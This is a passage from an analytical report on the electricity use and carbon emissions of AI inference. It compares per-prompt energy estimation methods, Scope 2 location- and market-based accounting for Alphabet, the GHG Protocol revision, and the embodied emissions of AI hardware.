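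Epoch AI bases its estimate of 0.3 Wh on the number of operations needed to generate an answer. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 500-token answer from a model with about 100 billion active parameters takes about 100 trillion operations. An H100 GPU at its full rated speed could do this in roughly an eighth of a second. If the GPU and its share of the server draw 0.9 kilowatts, 0.3 Wh would run them for 1.2 seconds, which implies that the GPU works at about a tenth of its rated speed. At a twentieth, the estimate would double. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* reports that estimates based on operation counts or theoretical utilisation fall well below real energy use.

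Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, replaced the arithmetic with observed response times. They took speeds for 30 models from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and calculated:

Energy per prompt = (wait for the first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second) × the prompt's share of server power × PUE

The GPT-4o estimate assumes an eight-GPU server rated at 10.2 kilowatts, a PUE of 1.12 and a batch of eight prompts, with the GPUs drawing 45 to 60 percent of their maximum power and the other parts drawing half of theirs. Each prompt's share is about 0.65 kilowatts. The result for a 300-token answer, 0.42 Wh, corresponds to a response time of about 2.1 seconds.

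Jegham and colleagues chose a batch size of eight as a midpoint because most services start to answer within a second, which earlier studies link to batches of 4 to 16. With the same speed and power, their result would halve to 0.21 Wh for a batch of 16 and double for a batch of four. They note that their figure is close to the 0.34 Wh OpenAI has given for an average query, but a similar total does not show that the batch size, hardware and power draw are each correct.

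Estimating energy from response speed can also get the direction of a change wrong. The formula always assigns more energy to a slower answer, but an operator who doubles the batch size makes each answer somewhat slower while using less energy for it. The highest of the original long-prompt results, 29 Wh, illustrates the problem. It is the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on its developer's own servers, for a prompt with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. The estimate for the same model and prompt on Microsoft's servers is 7.4 Wh.

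Jegham and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepSeek's less efficient infrastructure. But they assigned both services the same rated server power, and the PUE values differ by only 13 percent, so nearly all the difference comes from response times. DeepSeek may have slower chips or may simply run larger batches. Their results for two of Meta's models raise a similar doubt. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters and the same assumed hardware, but their estimates for a short prompt are 1.27 and 0.24 Wh, respectively.

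Estimates are much more accurate when the model and the hardware are known. In *SEALing the Gap*, Pathania, Mehra and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on about 3,000 benchmark results and compared its estimates with separate measurements of two older Llama models. The statistical model overestimated their energy use by 22 and 17 percent. In internal tests on models larger than those in its training data, its average error was 25 to 32 percent. These errors are small compared with the factor-of-two error from choosing the wrong batch size.

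### Estimates from server throughput

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, avoid having to guess the batch size. Their study, which the energy journal Joule published in 2026, uses the number of tokens that a whole server generates per second for all its users together. Their formula, without an efficiency factor that they set to 1 for today's systems, is:

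Energy per prompt (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ server's output tokens per second ÷ 3.6

Suppose a server draws 7.14 kilowatts and generates 2,300 tokens per second. A 300-token answer takes up 0.13 seconds of the server's time and uses 0.93 kilojoules. Dividing by 3.6 converts this to 0.26 watt-hours (Wh), and multiplying by a PUE of 1.2 brings it to 0.31 Wh.

By the same formula, Jegham and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o is higher because their assumed server is slower. It sends eight users 300 tokens each in 2.1 seconds, or about 1,140 tokens per second in total, half the rate in this example. But it draws less power, about 5.2 kilowatts, so the two estimates differ by less than the token rates do.

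Because nobody outside the companies knows the exact inputs, Oviedo and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random values from plausible ranges. Server power was centred on 70 percent of the maximum, and PUE was mostly between 1.05 and 1.40. Answer lengths followed an exponential distribution, with many short answers and a few very long ones. All prompts had 500 input tokens. Throughput came from published tests, many by NVIDIA, of fully loaded H100 servers.

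The main result combines three open models with more than 200 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Ultra.

| Type of prompt | Median output | Median energy | Middle half of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 300 tokens | 0.31 Wh | 0.16–0.60 Wh |
| Long reasoning | 5,000 tokens | 3.91 Wh | 2.15–7.05 Wh |

The long answers have about 17 times as many tokens but use only 13 times as much energy, because the fixed work of reading the prompt is spread over more output. Oviedo and colleagues think 3.91 Wh is probably too low. Their throughput data stop at about 4,000 output tokens, and they assume the speed stays constant after that, but real servers slow down as each prompt's cache grows.

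Throughput estimates based on a single test are also uncertain. For Llama 3.1 405B with 500 input and 2,000 output tokens, the study's data include two tests on the same number of H100s and at the same precision, one at 2,050 tokens per second and the other at 3,662. Since energy is inversely proportional to throughput, the choice of test changes the energy estimate by a factor of 1.8.

Oviedo and colleagues conclude that several prominent figures overstate the energy use of large services by a factor of 4 to 20. They criticise de Vries's estimate, AI Energy Score and two estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The table compares each figure with their own result, after they adjusted the measured and IEA figures for 8-bit precision.

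| Earlier figure | Energy | Oviedo and colleagues' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 Wh | 0.63 Wh | 4 |
| De Vries, ChatGPT | 2.9 Wh | 0.31 Wh | 9 |
| AI Energy Score, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 Wh | 0.09 Wh | 11 |
| IEA, Mixtral 8×22B | 1.25 Wh | 0.06 Wh | 21 |

Measurements with realistic batching support the lower figures. Version 3.0 of ML.ENERGY gives 0.04 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.21 Wh for the 405-billion-parameter version, both for the GPUs alone. Without adjustment, the AI Energy Score figure for the 70B model is more than 40 times the ML.ENERGY figure. It is correct for a server that handles one prompt at a time, but multiplying it by the traffic of a service that handles thousands at once overstates the service's energy use.

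### From a median prompt to a billion prompts

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary prompts a day would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or million kilowatt-hours). Multiplying their median of 0.31 Wh per prompt by a billion gives only 0.31 GWh. The other 0.42 GWh comes from two further steps.

The total depends on the mean, which is higher than the median because a few long answers use a lot of energy. The study also multiplies the total by 1.31 to account for parts of the fleet that its per-prompt figure leaves out. Dividing 0.73 Wh by 1.31 gives a mean of about 0.56 Wh, or 1.8 times the median.

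0.31 Wh × 1.8 = 0.56 Wh

0.56 Wh × 1.31 × 1 billion = 0.73 GWh

Answer length probably explains much of the factor of 1.8. The mean of an exponential distribution is 1.44 times its median, so a median of 300 tokens implies a mean of about 430. Differences between the three models and the spread in server power presumably account for the rest.

The factor of 1.31 is the product of 1.10 for networking, 1.10 for spare servers and 1.08 for demand that varies over the day between half and full load. A server at 75 percent of its capacity still uses 81 percent of its full-load energy, because it draws 2.7 kilowatts even when idle. Its energy per prompt is therefore 0.81 ÷ 0.75, or 1.08, times what it would be at full load.

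This also affects comparisons with Google's metered median of 0.24 Wh, which includes idle machines. Counting idle machines in a similar way would raise Oviedo and colleagues' median from 0.31 Wh to about 0.4 Wh.

The difference between median and mean grows when some prompts are very long. If a tenth of the billion prompts are reasoning prompts with a median of 5,000 output tokens, the study's total rises from 0.73 to 1.7 GWh. This implies that those prompts average about 8 Wh each and use roughly 60 percent of the electricity. The median for all prompts would rise only slightly, because nine out of ten are ordinary ones.

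### How busy real servers are

Eight employees of Microsoft, which sells AI services, wrote the Joule study, and its inputs describe well-run servers. The throughput tests use fully loaded machines, and in the model demand never falls below half its peak. In its announcement, Microsoft compares a large AI service to an airline that keeps its planes full and gives 0.16 to 0.60 Wh as the range for a typical query. That range covers only the middle half of the simulated prompts, so a quarter of them use more than 0.60 Wh.

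Real services can be much less busy. Fadel Argerich and colleagues cite measurements of leading companies' online services in which GPUs spent between 7 and 65 percent of their energy waiting for work. Oviedo and colleagues' allowances for uneven demand and spare servers together correspond to a share of about 16 percent. If the share were 65 percent, their total for a billion prompts would be more than twice as high. That error would be serious, but smaller than the four- to twentyfold overestimates they criticise.

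In other respects their assumptions are pessimistic. They assume H100 servers, although a newer Blackwell GPU generates 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens per second on Llama 3.1 405B. They also leave out techniques that some operators already use, such as running prefill and decode on separate machines. They estimate that better hardware would lower the median to 0.16 Wh, better serving to 0.11 Wh and better models to 0.08 Wh. Together, they project, these improvements could cut energy per prompt by a factor of 8 to 20, a figure they get by multiplying gains from separate studies.

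Benchmarks with a batch size of one have the opposite weakness, since running a popular chatbot that way would be too expensive. Google's metered result is the strongest evidence on this point because it includes idle time and partly filled batches on servers in everyday use, and it is close to the throughput estimate. For ordinary text prompts to a large service, a few tenths of a watt-hour is much better supported than 1 to 3 Wh. The higher range can still be right for small private deployments. Fadel Argerich and colleagues say these are growing quickly and are often less optimised, but the number of prompts they handle is unknown.

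### Reasoning, agents and completed tasks

Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on problems from a US mathematics competition with reasoning on and off. Energy per token was almost the same, but the model generated 5,991 tokens per problem without reasoning and 10,506 with it, so energy per problem rose from 50 to 87 Wh on a server that handled one problem at a time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, Jegham and colleagues estimate that a medium-length prompt uses 2.3 Wh at the lowest reasoning setting and 17 Wh at the highest.

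The number of prompts is an even weaker guide to energy use for agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop, in which it plans a step, uses a tool such as a search or a test program, reads the result and continues. Luo and colleagues gave an agent 50 real programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task used an average of 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh. The server takes about 35 minutes to use that much energy at its average power. One user request therefore used as much electricity as roughly 2,700 of Oviedo and colleagues' median prompts.

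The agent used 58 joules per output token, 63 times as much as the same server used when busy with chat prompts. Most of this gap comes from the lack of batching. The maths problems, which the server also handled one at a time, took 32 times as much energy per token as the busy server, and the agent took about twice as much as the maths problems. Tool use and longer inputs help to explain that doubling. While the agent's tools ran, GPU power fell from about 800 to 150 watts, but the host kept working. The model also had more text to read at each step.

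On a shared service, other users' prompts could fill those gaps and join the agent's batches. The agent generated about 51,000 tokens per task, which would take only 13 Wh at the busy server's 0.92 joules per token. Because batching does not remove the work of repeatedly processing a long history, a commercial coding agent probably uses more than 13 Wh for such a task, but less than 830 Wh. In the throughput data for Llama 3.1 405B, a server generates 3,662 tokens per second with 500-token prompts and 2,000-token answers, but only 579 with 5,000-token prompts and 500-token answers.

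In *Energy use of AI inference*, Mytton argues for measuring energy per completed task instead of per prompt. This figure would include every model call, tool call and retry behind a request. It also has to account for failures, since a low-energy attempt that fails may lead to several more.

Kashaniyan and Jannesari's data allow a simple version of this calculation. Phi-3 Mini solved 81.4 percent of a set of school maths problems with one answer each, and 89.8 percent when it wrote eight answers and took the most common result. On an older V100 GPU, energy per problem rose from 631 joules with one answer to 1,286 with eight. Dividing by the success rates gives 775 and 1,432 joules per correct result. Generating eight answers therefore solves more problems but uses 85 percent more energy for each one solved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

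More elaborate systems are not always more accurate. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) compared single queries with teams of agents on five software tasks, using six open models. The teams used 6.4 times as much energy on average. Single queries had the highest average accuracy on four of the five tasks, while the teams did best at finding security flaws.

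## Electricity emissions in company inventories, by location and by contract

The two Scope 2 methods can give very different emission factors for the same electricity. For the median Gemini prompt, which used 0.24 Wh, the location-based method gives about 0.083 grams of CO2e and the market-based method gives about 0.023 grams, the only one of the two figures that Google published.

### How contracts enter an inventory

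Most large companies calculate their emissions by the rules of the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development jointly run. Its current Scope 2 guidance dates from 2015. The guidance requires a location-based total, and also a market-based total where contractual information exists, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026).

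Both totals start from the same electricity use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, takes its use from bills, invoices and meter readings where it has them and estimates the rest from floor area, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on its 2025 data. The location-based total is calculated by multiplying the use on each grid by that grid's average emission factor.

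The market-based total also depends on certificates. A registry issues one to a wind or solar farm for each megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh) it generates. The farm's electricity mixes with everything else on the grid, so the certificate determines who may claim it. A company that holds the certificate can count one megawatt-hour of its own use at the farm's emission rate. That rate is zero because Scope 2 covers only the generation of electricity, not the manufacture of turbines or panels.

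Companies can buy certificates separately or together with electricity. Alphabet relies mainly on renewable tariffs from utilities and on power purchase agreements (PPAs), which are long-term contracts for the output of a wind or solar farm.

A company should use the residual mix for electricity that no contract covers, which is the grid's average emission rate excluding generation that other buyers have claimed. If a grid has no published residual mix, the 2015 rules let companies use the ordinary grid average.

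### The Gemini prompt under both methods

Elsworth and colleagues give Google's emission factors for two years, in grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based factor | 366 | 345 |
| Reduction credited to clean-energy purchases | 231 | 251 |
| Market-based factor | 135 | 94 |

Google calculates its factors once a year, so the researchers applied the 2024 factor to the prompt of May 2025. They used the market-based one:

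0.00024 kWh × 94 g/kWh = 0.023 g

The location-based factor gives a result 3.7 times as high:

0.00024 kWh × 345 g/kWh = 0.083 g

The difference of 0.060 grams is the credit for Google's clean-energy purchases. Elsworth and colleagues then add 0.010 grams for Scope 1 emissions and hardware manufacturing, for a total of 0.033 grams, published as 0.03. With location-based electricity emissions, the total would be 0.093 grams.

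The choice of method also affects the trend. Elsworth and colleagues report that Scope 2 emissions per median prompt fell 47-fold in a year, because energy use fell 33-fold and the market-based emission factor fell 1.4-fold. The location-based factor fell by only 6 percent between 2023 and 2024, so location-based emissions per prompt fell about 35-fold, almost entirely because of lower energy use.

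Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, and Alex de Vries-Gao, who made the 2023 estimate of 3 Wh for ChatGPT, told The Verge in August 2025 that Google should have given a location-based emissions figure as well as the market-based one. The GHG Protocol requires both in company inventories but not for single prompts, so Google broke no rule. Elsworth and colleagues state that all their emissions results are market-based. They also print the location-based factor, so readers can do the conversion, but they do not explain why they left out the location-based result.

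The objection is still a good one. Google already publishes both totals for the whole company, and adding the location-based figure for a prompt would have taken one line. Few people who see 0.03 grams in a news story will know that it includes a credit for contracts. The omission also makes comparisons misleading, since other developers, such as Mistral, have used the location-based method.

### Alphabet's electricity emissions in 2025

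The gap between the methods has widened since Google chose its factors for the study. Alphabet's Scope 2 emissions in 2025 were 15.15 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.82 million by the market-based method, a ratio of 5.4. Ernst & Young reviewed these figures in June 2026 and found no need for material corrections, but it gave only limited assurance, which involves much less checking than a full examination.

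The table shows the totals by region. The last two columns show emissions divided by electricity use, and they are approximate because Scope 2 also includes small amounts of purchased heat, steam and cooling. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| Region | Electricity use | Location-based | Market-based | Location-based per kWh | Market-based per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 32.2 TWh | 11.67 Mt | 0.78 Mt | 363 g | 24 g |
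| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 6.3 TWh | 1.10 Mt | 0.13 Mt | 175 g | 21 g |
| Latin America | 0.6 TWh | 0.13 Mt | 0.01 Mt | 204 g | 22 g |
| Asia Pacific | 4.5 TWh | 2.25 Mt | 1.88 Mt | 501 g | 420 g |
| World | 43.6 TWh | 15.15 Mt | 2.82 Mt | 348 g | 65 g |

These totals cover all of Alphabet, including Search, YouTube, cloud customers and offices. Data centres use 97 percent of the electricity, but Alphabet does not report how much of that goes to AI. Dividing the totals by a number of prompts therefore cannot verify the Gemini figure.

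The world average location-based rate is almost the same as in 2024, while the market-based average has dropped by about a third, from 94 to 65 grams per kilowatt-hour. A prompt that still used 0.24 Wh would now come to 0.016 grams by the market-based method, even with no change in the machines or in the average emissions of the grids that supply them.

Asia Pacific accounts for a tenth of Alphabet's electricity use but two thirds of its market-based emissions. Contracts remove 93 percent of the location-based total in North America, compared with 16 percent in Asia Pacific. If a 0.24 Wh prompt ran in an average North American facility, its emissions would be 0.087 grams by the location-based method and 0.006 grams by the market-based method. In Asia Pacific, the figures would be 0.12 and 0.10 grams. The prompt's emissions would therefore be 1.4 times as high in Asia Pacific as in North America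 by the location-based method and 17 times as high by the market-based method, regional differences that Google's single world average does not show.

Other technology companies show a similar regional pattern. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, found that those in East Asia and the Pacific got 18.5 percent of their electricity from renewable sources, compared with 68 percent for those in North America, according to Eco-Business' *Chinese and US tech firms drive bulk of digital power use*.

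Alphabet reports 2.82 million tonnes of emissions even though it also reports procuring renewable electricity equal to 100 percent of its use in 2025. The two figures are compatible because the 100 percent is a global total for the whole year. It includes 10.6 TWh of renewable electricity already on the grids where Alphabet operates, and surplus purchases in one region can offset a shortage in another. Alphabet's stricter regional accounts allocate renewable electricity to 83 percent of its use worldwide, 90 percent in North America and only 15 percent in Asia Pacific.

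### Double counting outside Europe

Under the market-based method, companies' reported emissions add up to the grid's actual emissions only if each unit of clean electricity is counted once. Suppose a grid supplies 1,000 megawatt-hours, 400 from wind and 600 from gas plants that emit 500 grams per kilowatt-hour. The grid emits 300 tonnes, an average of 300 grams per kilowatt-hour. A data-centre operator uses 400 megawatt-hours, buys certificates for all the wind power and reports zero emissions.

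The grid's other users consume the remaining 600 megawatt-hours. If they apply the residual mix of 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, they report 300 tonnes, which matches what the gas plants emitted. If they apply the grid average of 300 grams per kilowatt-hour, they report 180 tonnes. The other 120 tonnes appear in nobody's inventory, because the operator and the other users have both counted the wind power.

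According to Ernst & Young's report, comprehensive residual mixes exist only for Europe, and their absence elsewhere may lead to double counting. In 2025, about 7.4 TWh of Alphabet's electricity had no renewable supply allocated to it, and 96 percent of that was used outside the region that includes Europe.

Alphabet's market-based total is therefore probably too low, though no one can calculate the error without the missing data. The error may be small in Asia Pacific, which accounts for more than half of the uncovered electricity. If few companies there buy certificates, removing the claimed generation changes the grid average only slightly. The error would be larger in a region such as North America, where buyers have claimed much more of the generation.

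### What contracts and grid averages each capture

Supporters of market-based accounting argue that it rewards companies for something they can control. An operator can't clean up a regional grid alone, but it can sign a contract that helps a developer borrow money for a new wind farm. The operator's location-based total would barely fall as a result, because the new farm lowers the average emissions rate shared by every user of the grid. Google signed agreements for more than 12 gigawatts of clean energy in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. Any company would be unlikely to buy on that scale if it got no credit in its emissions reports.

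However, contracts vary in how much clean supply they add. Certificates from a hydroelectric dam built decades ago reduce the buyer's reported emissions by as much as certificates from a new solar farm, even though the dam would have run anyway. Google calls its 12 gigawatts "net-new", but the figure includes energy storage, which generates no electricity, and counts contracted capacity, some of which developers may never build. A market-based total is a reliable record of what a company bought but much weaker evidence that emissions fell by the same amount.

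The location-based method avoids this problem by giving data centres on the same grid the same emission factor, whatever their owners have bought. Differences in location-based emissions per prompt therefore reflect energy use and the choice of grid, which makes this method better for comparing the prompts of different developers. It also gives companies a reason to build where electricity is cleaner and, if the factors are hourly, to run flexible work at cleaner times.

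Location-based accounting uses a grid's average emissions, which can miss the effect of added demand. When a large data centre moves to a grid with plenty of hydroelectric power, its location-based emissions fall. But if the dams have no spare water, other customers may have to use more electricity from gas. For similar reasons, some respondents to the GHG Protocol's consultation doubted that choosing cleaner grids or hours does much to reduce real emissions.

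### Matching by the hour and by region

Current practice lets companies match certificates to electricity use over a whole year. A data centre that uses 100 kWh every hour needs 2,400 kWh a day. A solar farm that supplies 300 kWh an hour for eight hours generates the same amount, so the operator can use the farm's certificates to report zero market-based emissions. But gas or coal plants may supply the servers for the other 16 hours.

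With hourly matching, the operator can claim only 100 kWh in each of the eight sunny hours, or 800 kWh, a third of the total. If the residual mix emits 500 grams per kWh, the data centre reports 800 kilograms a day for the other 1,600 kWh instead of zero. To get closer to zero, the operator has to buy wind power or other supply for the night, store solar power in batteries, or move computing to the daytime.

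Under today's rules, a company can match a data centre in Virginia with a solar farm in Texas, although the Texas grid has only weak connections to the rest of the country. A deliverability rule would require matching by region, accepting only supply that could plausibly reach the data centre.

Supporters think these two conditions would make claims of clean power match the physical supply much more closely, and would direct money to the places and hours that lack clean power. Opponents point to the cost of collecting and auditing hourly data, and fear that some companies would stop buying clean energy. Supporters accept that companies would find it harder to report zero emissions, but see this as an advantage because a low figure would mean more. Their case is strongest for data centres, which use electricity day and night and belong mostly to companies that can afford the accounting.

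*A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google already tracks clean energy by the hour, using granular certificates that record when the electricity was generated. Alphabet uses emission factors from these certificates in its market-based total, though its headline renewable share is still an annual figure.

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which assesses companies' climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026) in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*. The requirement covers only disclosure, so a company could comply even if the match is poor.

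### What extra demand causes

Neither Scope 2 method estimates how much emissions rise when people send more prompts. Researchers estimate that increase with marginal accounting, a type of consequential method that compares grid emissions with and without the extra demand.

Suppose a grid with nuclear, wind and gas plants averages 345 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour. On a calm evening the nuclear plants are already at full power, so an extra kilowatt-hour comes from a gas plant and emits 450 grams. An additional 0.24 Wh prompt then adds 0.108 grams, compared with 0.083 grams if calculated from the average. On a stormy night, when operators are switching off surplus wind turbines, the same prompt might add no emissions.

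This approach comes closest to estimating how sending one more prompt would change emissions. But nobody can measure that change directly, because it depends on what the grid would have done otherwise. The result also depends on the timescale. One prompt affects only existing plants, but years of growing demand lead companies to build new ones, and the calculation should then use the new plants' emission factor. The results do not add up to a grid's total emissions, so they can't replace an inventory.

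Marginal accounting also makes the value of a clean-energy purchase depend on the grid it supplies. A solar farm usually avoids more emissions on a grid with many coal plants than on one that already has surplus solar power at noon. Trellis reports that some energy strategists therefore expect consequential reporting to encourage investment on grids that still depend on fossil fuels. They want hourly matching to be optional.

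The weakness of avoided-emissions claims is that they depend on a hypothetical scenario. Google says that its efficiency work and clean-energy purchases avoided over 58 million tonnes of CO2e in 2025, compared with a scenario in which it took no action. That is nearly twice Alphabet's entire inventory of about 31 million tonnes, even with Scope 2 counted by location. The figure may follow correctly from its assumptions, but outsiders can't observe what Google would have emitted had it taken no action. The GHG Protocol therefore advises companies to report the effects of their actions separately and not subtract them from their emissions.

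### The unfinished revision of the Scope 2 rules

The GHG Protocol began to update its Scope 2 guidance in 2022. A working group of about 45 specialists drafted proposals over two years, and the organisation held a public consultation from October 2025 to January 2026. Companies would still have reported both totals, but the draft made several changes:

- Large organisations would have to match certificates to their electricity use by the hour. Smaller ones could keep annual matching.
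- Certificates would have to come from places that could plausibly deliver the electricity.
- Where no residual mix exists, companies would have to use a fossil-fuel emission factor for uncovered electricity, and could no longer use the grid average.
- For the location-based total, companies would use the most precise emission factor that is free, public and credible.

The fossil-fuel default would remove most of the double counting outside Europe. In the example grid above, users without contracts would have to use the gas plants' figure of 500 grams, so the missing 120 tonnes would be counted. On a real grid with a lot of unclaimed clean power, the same rule would overstate emissions, which would give utilities and governments a reason to publish proper residual mixes. The default received moderate support in the consultation.

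Hourly matching and deliverability received much less support. The GHG Protocol received nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries and found low support for both as drafted, especially among companies and industry groups. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62 percent of respondents, so the result mainly reflects the views of organisations that would have to do the work. Campaign groups and academics were split on hourly matching. Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* reports that Tim Mohin, the GHG Protocol's chief executive, nevertheless said the largest group of respondents wanted more rigorous rules. Both can be true, since a respondent may want stricter rules but reject these.

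The organisation's standards board discussed the responses in July 2026. The meeting summary, GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), describes two theories of how purchases reduce emissions. In the first, certificates should match electricity use in time and place and come from additional supply, so that purchases fund new plants where companies need them. In the second, annual matching and wide geographic boundaries keep the market large and cheap to enter, which brings more money into renewable energy overall.

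In an informal poll, a large majority of the board favoured developing two separate market-based metrics, each with its own requirements and permitted claims. The board made no formal decision and left open whether companies would have to report both metrics, one or neither. If the idea is adopted, a company could publish three Scope 2 figures for the same electricity, and a per-prompt figure labelled "market-based" would need to specify which of the two metrics it used.

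The GHG Protocol had planned a second consultation in 2026 and a final standard in 2027, but that timetable has slipped. In July 2026 it announced that it intends to merge its company standards with ISO 14064-1, the equivalent from the International Organization for Standardization (GHG Protocol, 2026). It now plans to consult on the combined standard in the second quarter of 2027 and publish it in the fourth quarter of 2028. The working group planned to meet in September 2026 to reconcile the comments. The dispute was still open in October, when *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight* (Worland, 2026) described executives turning guarded or silent whenever the subject came up.

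As of December 2026, the 2015 guidance still applies. Companies can continue to report annual matching, and figures like Google's 0.023 grams will comply with the rules for at least two more years.

### Generators, refrigerants and on-site gas

Alphabet's Scope 1 emissions came to 86,100 tonnes in 2025, from backup generators, gas heating, vehicles, aircraft and refrigerant leaks. Even if data centres produced all of these emissions, they would add only about 2 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 0.0005 grams for a 0.24 Wh prompt.

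Refrigerants account for nearly a third of that Scope 1 total. Alphabet's owned buildings leaked about 17 tonnes of hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in cooling systems, with the same warming effect as 26,900 tonnes of CO2. Where it lacks leakage data, Alphabet assumes 20 percent of the refrigerant escapes. Leaks in leased buildings go into Scope 2, so leaks from two identical cooling systems can be counted in different Scopes.

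Scope 1 becomes much more important when a data centre generates its own electricity. Several AI developers have turned to gas because a grid connection can take years. In July 2025, health officials in Shelby County, Tennessee, gave xAI, the developer of the Grok models, a permit for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. The turbines have a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. If they ran at full power all year and emitted 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, they would emit about 1.1 million tonnes, nearly 13 times Alphabet's Scope 1 total.

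When a company replaces grid electricity with on-site gas generation, its electricity emissions move from Scope 2 to Scope 1. A data centre that takes 1 TWh a year from a grid averaging 345 grams per kWh has location-based Scope 2 emissions of 345,000 tonnes. If the operator switches to its own gas turbines at 500 grams per kWh, Scope 2 falls to zero but Scope 1 rises by 500,000 tonnes, so emissions from its electricity rise by 45 percent. A per-prompt estimate that includes only purchased electricity would miss the turbines' emissions. Elsworth and colleagues' formula has a Scope 1 term that can include them.

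A company can't use certificates to reduce the emissions it reports from turbines it runs itself, because certificates apply only to purchased energy. A company that wants a low market-based total would therefore rather buy grid electricity with certificates, even if much of that electricity comes from gas, than burn the gas on site.

Ownership also affects the scope in which a company reports emissions. In 2025 the pipeline company Williams agreed to build and run gas plants for a Meta data centre in Ohio. Because Williams would operate the plants, their emissions would normally fall in Meta's Scope 2, not its Scope 1. The working group has discussed how certificates should apply to generation on the customer's side of the utility meter, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 TWG Meeting* (2025).

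Alphabet itself generated very little electricity on site in 2025. Its total use exceeded its grid purchases by about 0.1 TWh, or 0.3 percent, and its own renewable sources supplied about a fifth of that difference. It reports the fuel for the rest under fuel consumption rather than purchased electricity, so emissions from any future growth in on-site gas generation would count toward its Scope 1 total.

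### Emissions before the electricity arrives

The Scope 2 factors also leave out emissions from before and after generation. Gas wells and pipelines leak methane, mines and trains use energy to supply coal, and power lines lose some electricity on the way to the customer. Companies report these emissions in Scope 3, under "fuel- and energy-related activities".

For Alphabet, they came to 718,000 tonnes in 2025, a quarter of its market-based Scope 2 total. Spread over all its electricity, that is about 16 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 0.004 grams for a 0.24 Wh prompt. Elsworth and colleagues describe their Scope 3 term as embodied emissions, which suggests that the published 0.03 grams does not include the 0.004 grams.

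Contracts also reduce the reported upstream emissions of Alphabet's electricity. Alphabet calculates these emissions only for the electricity that renewable purchases do not cover, and it uses certificates to offset some of the grid losses. A location-based figure would be considerably higher because it would apply each grid's average upstream emissions to about six times as much electricity. Replacing 94 with 345 grams in the Gemini calculation therefore corrects only the Scope 2 part of the market-based credit.

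Some cooling electricity also ends up in Scope 3. When Alphabet rents space in data centres run by other firms, it counts the electricity for its own servers in Scope 2, but the electricity for cooling, lighting and security in the Scope 3 category "upstream leased assets". Emissions in that category came to 555,000 tonnes in 2025, including the upstream emissions of that electricity. The server electricity for a prompt answered in a rented building can therefore fall in Scope 2 and the cooling electricity in Scope 3, even though a per-prompt energy figure at the site boundary includes both.

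## Life-cycle studies of the hardware and its embodied emissions

Making an AI server emits roughly two to five tonnes of CO2e. Researchers estimate these embodied emissions with a life-cycle assessment (LCA), a standardised account of a product's impacts from raw materials to disposal. Published results range from 128 kilograms for a single accelerator card to about 1,500 kilograms for an accelerator with its share of the host, storage, power and cooling equipment. Most of this difference comes from what each study includes.

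### From a parts list to kilograms of CO2e

Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, describe each step for five models of Google's TPU. Their unit of analysis is one AI computer, with its host tray and accelerator trays. They listed the parts from design records and supplier data, took trays apart to fill gaps in the list, and estimated the emissions from making each part.

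Chips need the most detailed modelling. A factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer, so emissions rise with the area of the chip (the die) and with the number of steps, and finer circuits need more steps. Faulty chips raise the emissions attributed to each working chip. If processing a wafer emits 800 kilograms and the wafer holds 100 chips, each working chip accounts for 8 kilograms if none fail and 10 kilograms if 20 fail. Factories also use fluorinated gases that warm the climate far more than CO2 does, so emissions depend on how much of the gas they destroy before it escapes. Schneider and colleagues entered Google's die sizes, failure rates and gas controls into a chip factory model developed by the Belgian research institute IMEC. For each component, they used the electricity mix of the country that makes it.

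Memory, which is also made of silicon, accounts for an average of 38 percent of manufacturing emissions in the five TPU computers. That figure covers both the stacks of fast memory beside the accelerator's main chip and the host's memory.

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, reduce the calculation for a graphics card to three terms:

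Emissions of a card = die area × emissions per cm² + (memory capacity ÷ memory density) × emissions per cm² of memory + a fixed amount for the other parts

The embodied emissions of an NVIDIA A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory total 123 kilograms. The main chip accounts for 16 kilograms (about 8.3 square centimetres at 1.97 kilograms per square centimetre), and the memory for 74 kilograms (21.3 square centimetres at 3.45 kilograms per square centimetre). The board, heatsink and casing add the other 33 kilograms.

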